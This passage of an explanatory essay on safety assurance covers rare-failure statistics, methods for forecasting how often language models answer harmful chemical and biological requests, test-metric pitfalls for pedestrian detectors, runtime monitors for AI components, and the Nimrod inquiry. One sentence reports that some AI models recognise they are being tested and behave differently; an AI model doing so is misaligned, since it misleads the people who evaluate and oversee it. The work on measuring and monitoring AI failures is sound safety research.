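A mathematical result gives reason to expect a pattern of this kind. Under fairly general conditions, the extremes of a large sample approach one of only three types of distribution, whatever the distribution of ordinary values. In the Gumbel type, the logarithm of the number of events falls in a straight line, as in the table. In the Weibull type, the tail ends at some value, and if that value is above zero seconds, there will be no collisions. In the Fréchet type, the tail thins much more slowly, so extreme events are more common than a straight line would imply.

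There may not be enough data to tell which type applies. If the number of events fell only fivefold in each of the last two steps of the table, there would be 0.4 collisions in 10,000 hours instead of 0.1. Ten events below one second are too few to tell these possibilities apart. Testers could use the 100 events below 1.5 seconds instead, but the theory describes only the extreme end of the distribution, and those events may not be extreme enough.

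Extrapolation is also wrong if collisions have a different cause from close calls. The close calls in the table are cases where the car detected a danger and reacted late. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian does not brake, and it may go straight from normal driving to a collision. If such collisions happen once in 20,000 hours, the true collision rate is six times the extrapolated one, but the fleet's record of close calls looks much the same. Extreme value theory can extend a pattern to rarer events of the same kind, but engineers need to understand the system to know whether the accidents they fear are of that kind.

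### Rare outputs of language models

Rare failures are particularly important for language models because so many people use them. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10 million queries, a service that handles a billion queries a day will give 100 such answers daily. Testing directly for a rate of one in 10 million would take 30 million queries without a dangerous answer. Safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries.

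The randomness in a language model's choice of words gives testers one advantage. The same prompt can produce a refusal 999 times and a dangerous answer once. A tester can therefore measure each prompt's probability of producing a failure, even if no failure appears in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this probability in much the same way as time to collision. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

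They call the probability that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. They convert it to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ. The line assumes a tail of the Gumbel type. Extending it to a larger n gives a forecast for the most dangerous of n prompts.

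An invented example shows what the line implies. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will shrink by a third with every further tenfold increase:

| Number of prompts | Probability for the most dangerous prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
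| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see only harmless answers.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared the forecasts with the results for up to 90,000 others. For most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence from the model's word probabilities, which avoided generating thousands of answers.

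The forecast for the most dangerous prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, underestimated it in 72%.

The average error was less reassuring, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must typically have been off by a factor of more than 3,000. A developer who makes a single forecast before releasing a model cannot tell which group the forecast belongs to. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that results based on ten prompts depend on which ten happen to be in the test, and suggest adding estimates of uncertainty.

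They also looked at the chance that at least one of n queries produces the harmful sentence, which is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This chance can be high even if no single prompt is very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up. Forecasts based on 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

The deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but they could not check it. They also drew the test prompts and the deployment prompts from the same source, but real users may ask different questions, and people who want dangerous instructions will change their wording until something works.

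### Making failures common enough to count

Another group of methods changes the test conditions so that failures happen often, then corrects for the change. The most widely used is importance sampling. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in 10,000 times, and testers alter a copy so that it gives one half the time. If each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely from the copy, the testers count it as 1/5,000 of a failure. In 500 answers from the copy, they find about 250 harmful ones, which count as 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives the original model's failure rate, one in 10,000. The original would probably have given no harmful answers in 500 attempts.

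Before Jones and colleagues, Wu and Hilton (2024) worked on a simpler version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They studied how often random text would make very small models produce one particular word or word fragment. They found the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running each model more than four billion times on each type of text. They then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

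Importance sampling, which here used altered input text, gave the best results, but it works only if it can find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code from which nobody can work backwards to the input. No search would find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the output as random makes the probability of that code easy to estimate.

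They therefore also tried a method that needs no observed failures. It records the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a word, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 records into about four billion artificial ones. As with BMW's three sensors, the gain comes from assuming that the parts are independent.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) say in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this assumption fails here as well. The method ensures that the two parts are uncorrelated, which is weaker than independence, and it tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities. Importance sampling often underestimates them, because it finds no failures and returns an estimate of zero.

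Parulekar and Liu propose a method that divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the samples closest to failure, creates variations of them, and measures how many get closer still. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, the method did better than the recombination method on two of three small models and about equally well on the third. When underestimates counted as much worse, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate. In a safety claim, it is usually better to overestimate the probability of failure somewhat than to underestimate it.

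Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to full answers from larger models. They first sent 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B also complied with 1.6% on single answers, but with 64% on repeated answers, so the two models differed in their rare behaviour despite having the same ordinary test score.

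They then made unsafe copies by adjusting the models' internal signals, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples that direct testing needs. For probabilities of about one in 10,000, 500 samples were enough. The method requires access to the inside of the model, and the estimate also depends on the program that decides which answers are harmful. If one answer in 10,000 is a real failure and the program wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will produce about ten false alarms for every real failure.

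Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a method that also works in steps but needs only prompts and answers, not internal access. They could therefore use it on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated how often models produce extremely long answers, which waste computing power, using as few as 200 prompts. Length suits the method because a fairly long answer is a step towards an extremely long one, but steps towards a single dangerous sentence are harder to define.

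All these estimates depend on the prompts. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts by converting random numbers into strings of words. This lets them define the probability of every prompt exactly, but the text is unlike anything a user would normally write. When they used a different model to convert the numbers, the estimates changed. They recommend using their figures to compare models on the same set of prompts, and warn against reading them as the failure rate that users will experience.

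## When does a good test score fail to support a safety claim?

A language model's estimated failure rate depends on the prompts that testers send, and a detector's score likewise depends on its test images. Suppose testers run a pedestrian detector on 40,000 images, each with one labelled pedestrian. It finds the pedestrian in 39,800 of them, a recall of 99.5%, and the safety claim requires 98%. If the images are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 99.4% to 99.6%, so chance cannot explain the margin.

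That interval accounts only for chance in which images were drawn from the source. Using it to support a safety claim also means assuming that the labels are right, that the images resemble what the car will encounter, and that all misses are equally bad. A larger test narrows the interval but doesn't make these assumptions more likely to be true.

### Wrong labels

Testers count hits and misses by comparing the detector's output with labels, which people usually draw by hand. If the annotators overlook a pedestrian in a dark doorway, the detector can miss the same person without lowering its score. Suppose the 40,000 images really contain 40,400 pedestrians, and both the annotators and the detector missed the other 400. The true recall is then 98.5%. People and detectors probably have trouble with many of the same objects, so missing labels will tend to hide the detector's misses.

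Labeling errors can be common. Researchers who rechecked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used collection of driving recordings, found that about 18% were missing or inaccurate.

A cautious way to allow for wrong labels is to assume that each one hides a failure. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) adds the probability of a labelling fault to the failure rate from the test. In its example, testers could accept a component with 149 missed objects if the labels were perfect, but only one with fewer than 64 if one label in a thousand were wrong. The paper also considers arguing that the team cleaned its labels as far as was reasonably practicable. That argument assumes the remaining errors are too few to affect the target, which the team needs to show.

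Label errors matter more when the target is stricter. The pedestrian detector, with a measured miss rate of 0.5% and a limit of 2%, would still pass if 1% of the labels hid a miss. If the limit were one miss in 100,000, auditors would have to recheck about 300,000 labels without finding an error to show that label errors alone did not exceed that limit.

Wrong labels can also mislead developers before the final test. *PaTAS* (2025), a paper on measuring trust in neural networks, notes that even a small share of mislabelled samples can change which of several models ranks highest. A model trained on tampered data may score well on standard metrics and still have learned the wrong patterns.

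### Averages that hide a dangerous condition

Suppose 99% of the images show ordinary conditions, in which the detector finds 99.7% of pedestrians. The other 1% show fog at dusk, in which it finds 80%. Its overall recall is

0.99 × 0.997 + 0.01 × 0.80 ≈ 0.995.

The detector's overall score is still 99.5%, but about 120 of the 200 misses happen in the 39,600 ordinary images and 80 in the 400 foggy ones. The detector is therefore about 67 times as likely to miss a pedestrian in fog, and the average score doesn't show that it is safe for someone who walks home along a foggy road every evening.

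Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, a framework published in August 2026, estimate performance separately for each situation. Engineers divide the operating domain by conditions such as weather and time of day, count hits and misses in each combination, and weight the results by how often each combination occurs. To try this out, Herd and colleagues trained a current object detector on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 driving images with labels for weather and time of day. On the validation images, it performed as follows for people:

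| Situation | Found | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 22.7% |

The detector's overall recall of 65% is almost the same as its recall on clear days and almost three times its recall in fog. This difference between conditions matters more here than the overall figure, although 65% is also too low for a detector that controls a car's brakes.

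Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk mainly as a gap in the data, which calls for more testing in those conditions or for keeping the system out of them. The counts also suggest a real weakness. With 22 people, the true recall could be anywhere from about 10% to 44%, and even 44% is far below the average. This range assumes that the 22 people are independent cases, and the evidence is much weaker if most of them appear in the same two or three images.

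A car in service cannot always identify the conditions it is driving in. If its sensors suggest an 80% chance of rain, CUBICS counts a miss as 0.8 of a miss in the rain and 0.2 of a miss in the dry. To test the effect of sensor errors, Herd and colleagues moved up to half of the clear-day results into the records for snowy nights and foggy dawns. The estimates for both rose towards the clear-day figure, and the foggy-dawn estimate changed visibly after only a few errors because it was based on so little data.

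Dividing the data into situations also increases the number of tests needed. Twelve yes-or-no conditions give 4,096 situations, and showing 99% recall in each would take about 300 tests without a miss, or 1.2 million in all. Failures can still cluster within a situation, for instance among people in dark clothing at night. CUBICS also weights old and new results equally, even if the model's performance has drifted, and the estimate omits situations that nobody listed.

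### A target met in one condition and tested in another

Engineers who discard detections with low confidence scores need those scores to be well calibrated. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) describes a detector as well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of its detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Calibration can deteriorate when conditions change. According to *PaTAS*, the usual remedy of rescaling the scores after training assumes clean data, so the rescaled scores can still be misleading if the inputs are corrupted.

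*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, an October 2026 lidar study, tested whether a target met under one condition is still met under another. Its detector combined four separately trained neural networks for finding cars. The researchers used two measures of uncertainty, one based on how much the networks' estimates of a car's position and size differed, and the other on the networks' confidence that the car was there. They discarded every detection above an uncertainty threshold, chosen so that the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames, would not exceed a set target. The least strict target was 1%.

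They then used the same threshold in a different condition. They switched in both directions between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own detector. For each change, they used a statistical test with a 5% error probability to check whether the new condition met the limit or exceeded it, or whether the result was inconclusive. They repeated everything with five random divisions of the data.

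When the researchers counted each frame as an independent test, thresholds often failed to hold under new conditions. The share of wrong detections exceeded the 1% limit in all five divisions after one move from nuScenes to KITTI, and in some divisions after changes in distance. Rain did not produce a clear failure at 1%. The researchers also explored a looser limit of 10%. At that limit, moving from near to far cars and from clear weather to rain each led to failures in at least four of the five divisions for at least one measure of uncertainty, but the reverse moves did not.

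The transferred thresholds that met the 1% limit were hardly more reassuring than those that failed, because they all discarded at least 71% of the correct detections, and one discarded nearly all of them. A detector can avoid false reports by reporting no cars at all, so the researchers recommend a second target for the share of real cars whose detections reach the route-planning software.

The area under the ROC curve, a popular summary score, also did not show the problem in rain. It measures how well the uncertainty values separate correct detections from wrong ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For one measure of uncertainty, it rose slightly in rain, from 0.844 to 0.856. But with the threshold set for the 10% limit, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17%. This happened because wrong detections were more common in rain (42% of all detections,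 compared with 33%) and were spread differently over the frames, neither of which affects the score.

All of these results depend on treating frames as independent, but successive labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same cars from nearly the same place. When the researchers counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of 240 comparisons gave a definite answer, down from 168, and all five showed that the 10% limit was met. By the zero-failure bound, a 1% limit requires, for each condition, at least 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, 24 of them in daytime rain.

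The study's several thousand frames were enough to produce a score that looked reliable, but not to establish whether the 1% target held in either weather. The study therefore does not prove that the target fails in rain, and the rainy recordings also came from different places with different traffic. With general-purpose AI models, the test itself can be the changed condition, because some models recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

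### Misses with unequal consequences

Recall gives a distant, half-hidden pedestrian the same weight as one directly in front of the car. Suppose two detectors each miss 200 people in the 40,000 images, and 4,000 of the images show somebody within braking distance. The first detector misses 10 of these nearby people and the second misses 180. Both have an overall recall of 99.5%, but for nearby people the first has a recall of 99.75% and the second 95.5%, so only the first would meet a 98% target for that group.

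Herd and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their estimates and suggest giving more weight to more serious misses. Somebody then has to decide whether missing a person at 20 metres is five times or fifty times as bad as missing one at 100 metres. Setting separate limits for near and far avoids that choice, but each limit is then based on fewer images. Both approaches also need an analysis of which misses are dangerous, like the one Salay and colleagues did for a stopped car.

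### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Engineers usually describe such doubts in words next to the score. Some researchers want to include them in the number itself. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, do this with subjective logic, a method of calculating with uncertain beliefs. An opinion about a claim has three parts, belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to one. After r successes and s failures, they are

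b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Before any test, the opinion is entirely uncertain. The BDD100K images included only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. Recall for that situation is therefore 0%, but one image is weak evidence, so the corresponding opinion has a disbelief of one-third and an uncertainty of two-thirds.

To get a single estimate, engineers add a fraction of the uncertainty to the belief. This fraction, called the base rate, is usually one-half, which gives 33% for the truck. Herd and Heinemann (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that this is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts. BMW's engineers made the same correction for their three sensors. Each opinion also corresponds to a Beta distribution, a standard curve for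 an unknown probability, which engineers can use to calculate an interval. For a single set of test results, subjective logic therefore gives the same answer as ordinary statistics.

Engineers can combine their opinion of a claim with their opinion of its evidence by trust discounting. If their belief in the quality of the evidence is t, they multiply both their belief in the claim (b) and their disbelief (d) by t, then add the amount removed to the uncertainty.

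Suppose engineers apply it to the pedestrian detector above, which found 39,800 of 40,000 people against a target of 98%. They have a belief of 0.995 in the labels and 0.99 in the representativeness of the images, which together give t = 0.995 × 0.99 ≈ 0.985:

| | Test alone | With doubts about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.99495 | 0.9801 |
| Disbelief | 0.0050 | 0.0049 |
| Uncertainty | 0.00005 | 0.0150 |
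| Estimated recall | 99.5% | 98.76% |
| Lower end of 95% interval | 99.4% | 96.3% |

The estimate still meets the target, but the lower bound no longer does. With doubts of 1% or less, the 40,000 tests leave an uncertainty of 0.015, about the same as 130 tests would leave without those doubts. Testing a million more images would hardly change the result. To support the claim again, the engineers would have to find out more about their labels and the roads where the car will drive.

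The meaning of the 96.3% is less clear. If t = 0.985 means that 1.5% of the results are unreliable, then even if every one of them were an uncounted miss, recall in the test would be 98.0%, well above the calculated bound. But if a belief of 0.99 in representativeness means a 1% chance that the whole test is irrelevant to the roads in question, recall could be far lower than 96.3%. Herd and Burton acknowledge that they have not yet checked how well their distributions capture the actual statistical uncertainty.

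For people, CUBICS's combined opinion over all situations has 21 times as much uncertainty as a simple count of all the images. In effect, nearly 25,000 people count as about 1,150, and the 95% interval widens from ±0.6 to about ±2.8 percentage points. The narrower interval is still correct for new images with the same mix of weather, because the average already includes foggy images. The wider one makes sense if nobody knows how often fog will occur.

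### An experiment with traffic signs

Herd and Burton tried the method on a neural network that classifies German traffic signs. A car that drives itself on the motorway would use the network to recognise construction signs, and would then hand control back to the driver. The network recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. Herd and Burton recommend a conservative value of 95.6% to allow for the small number of signs, and 94% after a further allowance for calibration.

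They describe these values as the lower ends of 95% intervals, but their formulas give 96.2% and 95.0% at that level. The published figures fit 99% intervals. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, an account of the same experiment by Fraunhofer IKS, the German institute where the work took place, gives 96% and 95%.

The allowance for calibration is harder to justify than the one for sample size, because the network missed ten signs whatever its confidence scores were. Poor calibration is a good reason to distrust software that relies on those scores, but it doesn't make the count of 470 less accurate. Herd and Burton measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where 0 is best, and they calculate it only for images of construction signs. A network that labelled everything a construction sign with complete confidence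 would get a perfect 0 on those images, so the score can't detect that kind of overconfidence.

They also examined coverage, the share of listed combinations of conditions, such as rain at night, that appear in the data. The lower bound fell to 91% when 1% of the combinations were missing and to 70% when 10% were missing. Coverage gives the same weight to a combination the car meets every day and one it meets once in ten years. It can therefore look poor when little of importance is missing, or good when a common condition is missing.

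### What testers measure and what they judge

Testers measure hits, misses and confidence scores. They can also measure label quality by having auditors recheck a random sample. If the auditors find 5 wrong labels in 1,000, the formula gives a belief of 995/1,002, or about 0.993, assuming the auditors are right.

Engineers can only partly measure how representative the test images are. They can compare the share of night-time images in the test with the share of customers' driving that happens at night, and do the same for rain or road type, but not for a condition that nobody thought to record. A belief of 0.99 that the images are representative in every respect that matters is therefore an expert's judgement, even though it is expressed as a number.

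Herd and Heinemann's traffic cone detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, a recall of 95.66%. These counts leave an uncertainty of only 0.0008, but Herd and Heinemann used their judgement to add more because they knew too little about the quality of the dataset. In *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance* (2024), Herd, Zacchi and Burton likewise base some opinions on measurements and others on qualitative judgement, and put both through the same calculation. A reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell how much of it came from measurement and how much from judgement.

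The base rate is another judgement. When Herd and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk rose from 21.7% to 28.3%, while the estimate for clear days changed by less than 0.05 percentage points. Judgement has the most influence in conditions with the least data, and these are often the dangerous ones.

Trust discounting also involves choices. It converts both known flaws in the data and ignorance about the data into uncertainty, without distinguishing between them. It also multiplies doubts about labels and doubts about representativeness as if they were independent, although annotators may make most of their mistakes on foggy scenes, which the dataset has too few of.

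In the pedestrian example, the lower bound meets the 98% target only if the combined belief in the data is at least about 0.994, so it fails at 0.985. Few experts could reliably say which of those two numbers describes their own confidence in a dataset. The calculation is still useful for finding out how much doubt about the data would make a claim fail, which in this case is very little. There is also disagreement about whether such figures can be combined into a score for an entire safety argument.

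### Conditions for relying on a metric

A test score can bear weight in a safety claim under these conditions:

- The metric counts the errors that could lead to the accident in question, and any dangerous error it leaves out has a limit of its own.
- Auditors have rechecked a random sample of the labels, and the errors that remain are small compared with the margin between the score and the target.
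- The system meets the target separately in each condition that engineers have reason to think affects it. Where it does not, it stays out of that condition or another part of the vehicle compensates.
- The test includes enough independent cases in each of those conditions, with a single recording counted as one case unless somebody can show that its frames are independent.
- The developers fixed the model, its thresholds and the target before the test, and the same model and thresholds go into service.
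- The claim states which of its inputs are judgements, and it still holds when those judgements change by as much as informed people might disagree about them.

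## What can qualitative arguments establish, and how do they fail?

Testers cannot meet several of these conditions by running more tests, and no test score shows that the engineers thought of every hazard or tested against the right requirement. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) states that testing alone is insufficient for assurance.

*The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly) describes an accident at Warsaw in September 1993 in which an Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain and failed to slow down, even though its software met all its requirements. Spoilers and thrust reversers help to stop the aircraft on the runway but could be catastrophic in the air, so the software activated them only on the ground. In simplified form, it activated the spoilers only if each of the two main landing gear legs carried more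 than 12 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. It activated the thrust reversers only if the weight condition was met. The pilots had banked the aircraft to the right for a crosswind that turned out to be a tailwind, so it touched down on one leg, and that leg's wheels slid on the water and did not spin fast enough. The pilots could not override the software. The aircraft left the runway and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died.

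A million simulated landings scored against those requirements would have shown no failure. To find the flaw, somebody had to ask whether "weight on both legs or fast wheels" means the same as "on the ground" in every kind of landing. Answering that takes knowledge of aircraft, runways and weather.

Reasoning can also cover situations that nobody has tested, if it relies on a known mechanism. For example, a steel stop can prevent a valve from opening more than halfway, whatever signal the valve's controller sends. Engineers can inspect the stop and calculate its strength in a few days, while showing by testing alone that the valve almost never opens too far would take far longer. The stop might still break, but engineers can estimate the rate of such random hardware failures.

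### The 4+1 principles

Hawkins, Habli and Kelly identified four principles behind the software safety standards for aircraft, trains, cars and industrial equipment, and a fifth that governs how thoroughly developers apply the other four. They call these the "4+1" principles. Machine learning makes each one harder to follow, for reasons given in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation.

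Software safety requirements must address how software can contribute to hazards in the whole system. Some infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream, registered one keystroke as several, so an entry of 10 millilitres an hour could register as 100. A requirement to deliver the registered rate accurately would not have prevented this. Engineers can name the hazard for a learned detector, such as a missed pedestrian, but they cannot write down what counts as a pedestrian in every possible image. Adelard points out that anyone who could specify the right output for every input could probably write a conventional program instead.

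Developers must also preserve the intent of a requirement as they break it down into detailed ones, which did not happen at Warsaw. For a learned model, the breakdown ends in a set of training data, which Adelard regards as the model's real specification. If everyone in the training images is standing, the detector may learn to ignore people who have fallen over, even though nobody intended it to.

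The software must then satisfy its requirements. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999, probably because a software error shut down its descent engines too early. Its testers had not adequately checked how the software handled brief false signals from the touchdown sensors. Testers of conventional software look for errors at boundaries. If an alarm should sound above 300 degrees, they try 299, 300 and 301, and the program's code gives them reason to expect that it will behave the same way at 250 as at 299, and at 350 as at 301. According to Adelard, testers have no such reason with learned models, which can have defects far from any boundary.

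Another principle concerns hazardous behaviour that developers introduce themselves. In 2005, a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur gave its crew false warnings, and its autopilot behaved dangerously until they disengaged it. One of the aircraft's accelerometers had failed about four years earlier, and the software had correctly ignored it. But the software did not keep its record of the fault after a restart, so when a second accelerometer failed, it started using the first one again. An analyst could have found this flaw by working through what happens after a restart, but nobody can trace a neural network's behaviour in this way. Adelard gives the example of a model that is meant to detect anomalies in X-rays but instead learns to recognise the name of the hospital that supplied most of the positive cases. It would score well on other X-rays from the same hospitals.

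The "+1" principle is that confidence in the software should match its contribution to risk. The Boeing 777 has no backup if its primary flight computers fail, so its developers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear plant, a hard-wired system backs up the computerised one that shuts down the reactor, so the engineers needed less confidence in the software. Developers of a learned model have fewer ways to increase confidence. They can control their data and training more carefully but cannot review the model's reasoning line by line.

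### Does rigorous development lower failure rates?

Matching rigour to risk makes sense only if more rigorous development leads to fewer dangerous failures. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) note in *Software safety* that engineers usually state the safety integrity of a whole system as a number, such as a failure rate. When they assign software a level of rigour instead, someone has to judge how many failures that level prevents. Kelly (2014) observes in *Software Certification* that some people draw their confidence from compliance with software standards, although the standards do not agree with one another.

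The best evidence for rigour comes from civil aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, which means checking that a system satisfies its safety requirements. They attribute all the failures to requirements that did not address the hazards. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, the requirements did not address the failure of a single sensor that measures the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Developers achieved this record with slow, expensive and quite elementary methods, mainly code review, automated code analysis and testing.

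The record does not show how much of the success is due to rigour, because airliners also have redundant computers, trained pilots and experienced development teams, and there is no comparable fleet whose developers were less careful. Coding errors have killed people elsewhere, but the Patriot missile system, for example, differed from an airliner in far more than the rigour of its development. During the first Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers, partly because its software lost precision when converting numbers.

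The same record gives reason for caution about qualitative argument. Bloomfield and Rushby trace all the failures to deciding which hazards exist and what the requirements should be, which depends heavily on human judgement. Verification has worked very well, but it is difficult for learned models because engineers do not understand in detail how these models operate. Adelard adds that good practice improves conventional software largely because each stage of development finds and removes faults from earlier stages. A careful training process may not have the same effect, because retraining a model to remove one error may introduce others.

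### When nobody can show that the AI is reliable

Adelard concludes that, in all but the simplest applications, an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software. A nuclear operator that wants to use AI therefore has to argue that the whole plant stays safe even though the model will sometimes be wrong. Adelard describes three claims that could support this argument.

The operator can claim that the plant tolerates anything the model does. Suppose a model adjusts a pump and a valve to save energy, and conventional circuits keep the pump between 50% and 100% of full speed and the valve between 20% and 80% open. Engineers have to show that every combination within these limits is safe, since a slow pump and a mostly closed valve might each be harmless alone but together provide too little cooling. If they can, they need no evidence about the model's accuracy. The argument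 would work equally well for a random number generator, as Adelard notes, so the operator also has to justify using AI rather than a simpler controller.

A model with no connection to the safety systems can still affect safety, so it may not be easier to justify than a connected one. If it searches maintenance records for worrying trends and reports none, an engineer may postpone an inspection. The operator has to include this engineer in the analysis.

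Alternatively, the operator can claim that something else will catch the model's mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a separate guard, a component that checks the system as it runs and for which engineers can provide much stronger assurance. Adelard distinguishes monitors by what they check:

- Environment monitors check whether the model is working in conditions it was designed for. A meter can measure the light level, but no simple instrument can recognise every unusual scene. A learned monitor could try, but would be almost as hard to assure as the model itself. Sometimes it is easier to change the environment, for example by installing lamps.
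- Health monitors look for signs of uncertainty inside the model. They usually depend on the model they are checking, and Adelard warns against treating a model's confidence score as a probability or using it in reliability calculations.
- Behaviour monitors check the model's outputs against fixed limits, such as the area a robot may enter. The tighter the limits, the easier they are to enforce and the less useful the AI becomes.

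Checking outputs works best when a good answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. Adelard suggests that a model that proposes engineering designs could fail most of the time and still be acceptable, because conventional software can evaluate each design before anyone uses it. The evaluation must then be very accurate. If 999 of 1,000 designs are unsafe and the evaluation wrongly accepts one in 1,000 unsafe designs, about half of the accepted designs will be unsafe.

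When a monitor detects a problem, the system must reach a safe state or hand over control, usually to a person. That person needs to notice what is wrong and have time to act. A safety driver who has watched a car drive well for months may have stopped paying close attention.

The third claim is that the AI prevents more harm than it causes. A robot that occasionally drops a container may still be worth using if it spares workers from entering a radioactive building. This claim compares risks, so the operator can hardly make it without estimating some of them.

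All of these arguments become harder to make as the model gains authority. Engineers can list what a controller that operates one valve might do, but they can't list every sequence of actions that a system making its own plans might take. Adelard expects fully autonomous AI to be restricted to uses with no safety significance, or to places where external constraints limit what it can do, such as a robot in an enclosed space.

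### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the wider causes, concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during in-flight refuelling and that a hot-air duct had ignited it. The duct dated from about 1969, and modifications in about 1979 and 1989 had increased the danger.

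The Nimrod had a safety case, whose purpose was to find dangers of this kind. The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team produced it between 2001 and 2005. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard was in both groups. The company nevertheless gave its customer the impression that it had finished the work. The ministry's team later rated the fire hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved BAE Systems' work without having read any of its reports.

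Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Even a perfect record would not have justified that assumption. Suppose 30 aircraft each flew 500 hours a year for 30 years without such a fire. By the zero-failure bound, those 450,000 hours would still be consistent with one fire every 150,000 hours, or one every ten years across the fleet. The aircraft were also getting older, and the RAF was using them more heavily than before.

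*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists a dozen common faults in military safety cases and calls the result "paper safety". Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents, often to justify their fees. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod took no part in writing its safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. Auditors tended to check whether a safety case had followed the process rather than whether its argument was right. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases several years earlier, during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash.

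A numerical target alone would probably not have saved the aircraft. People who were already sure it was safe could have entered a reassuring probability as easily as the word "tolerable".

### How weak arguments come to look strong

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Even an honest and competent engineer who has to show that a car's radar compensates for its camera's failures can collect 500 encounters in which it did and will probably miss the cases in which it doesn't. An engineer who has to show the opposite is likely to find those cases, because they will start with difficult situations such as stationary vehicles under bridges.

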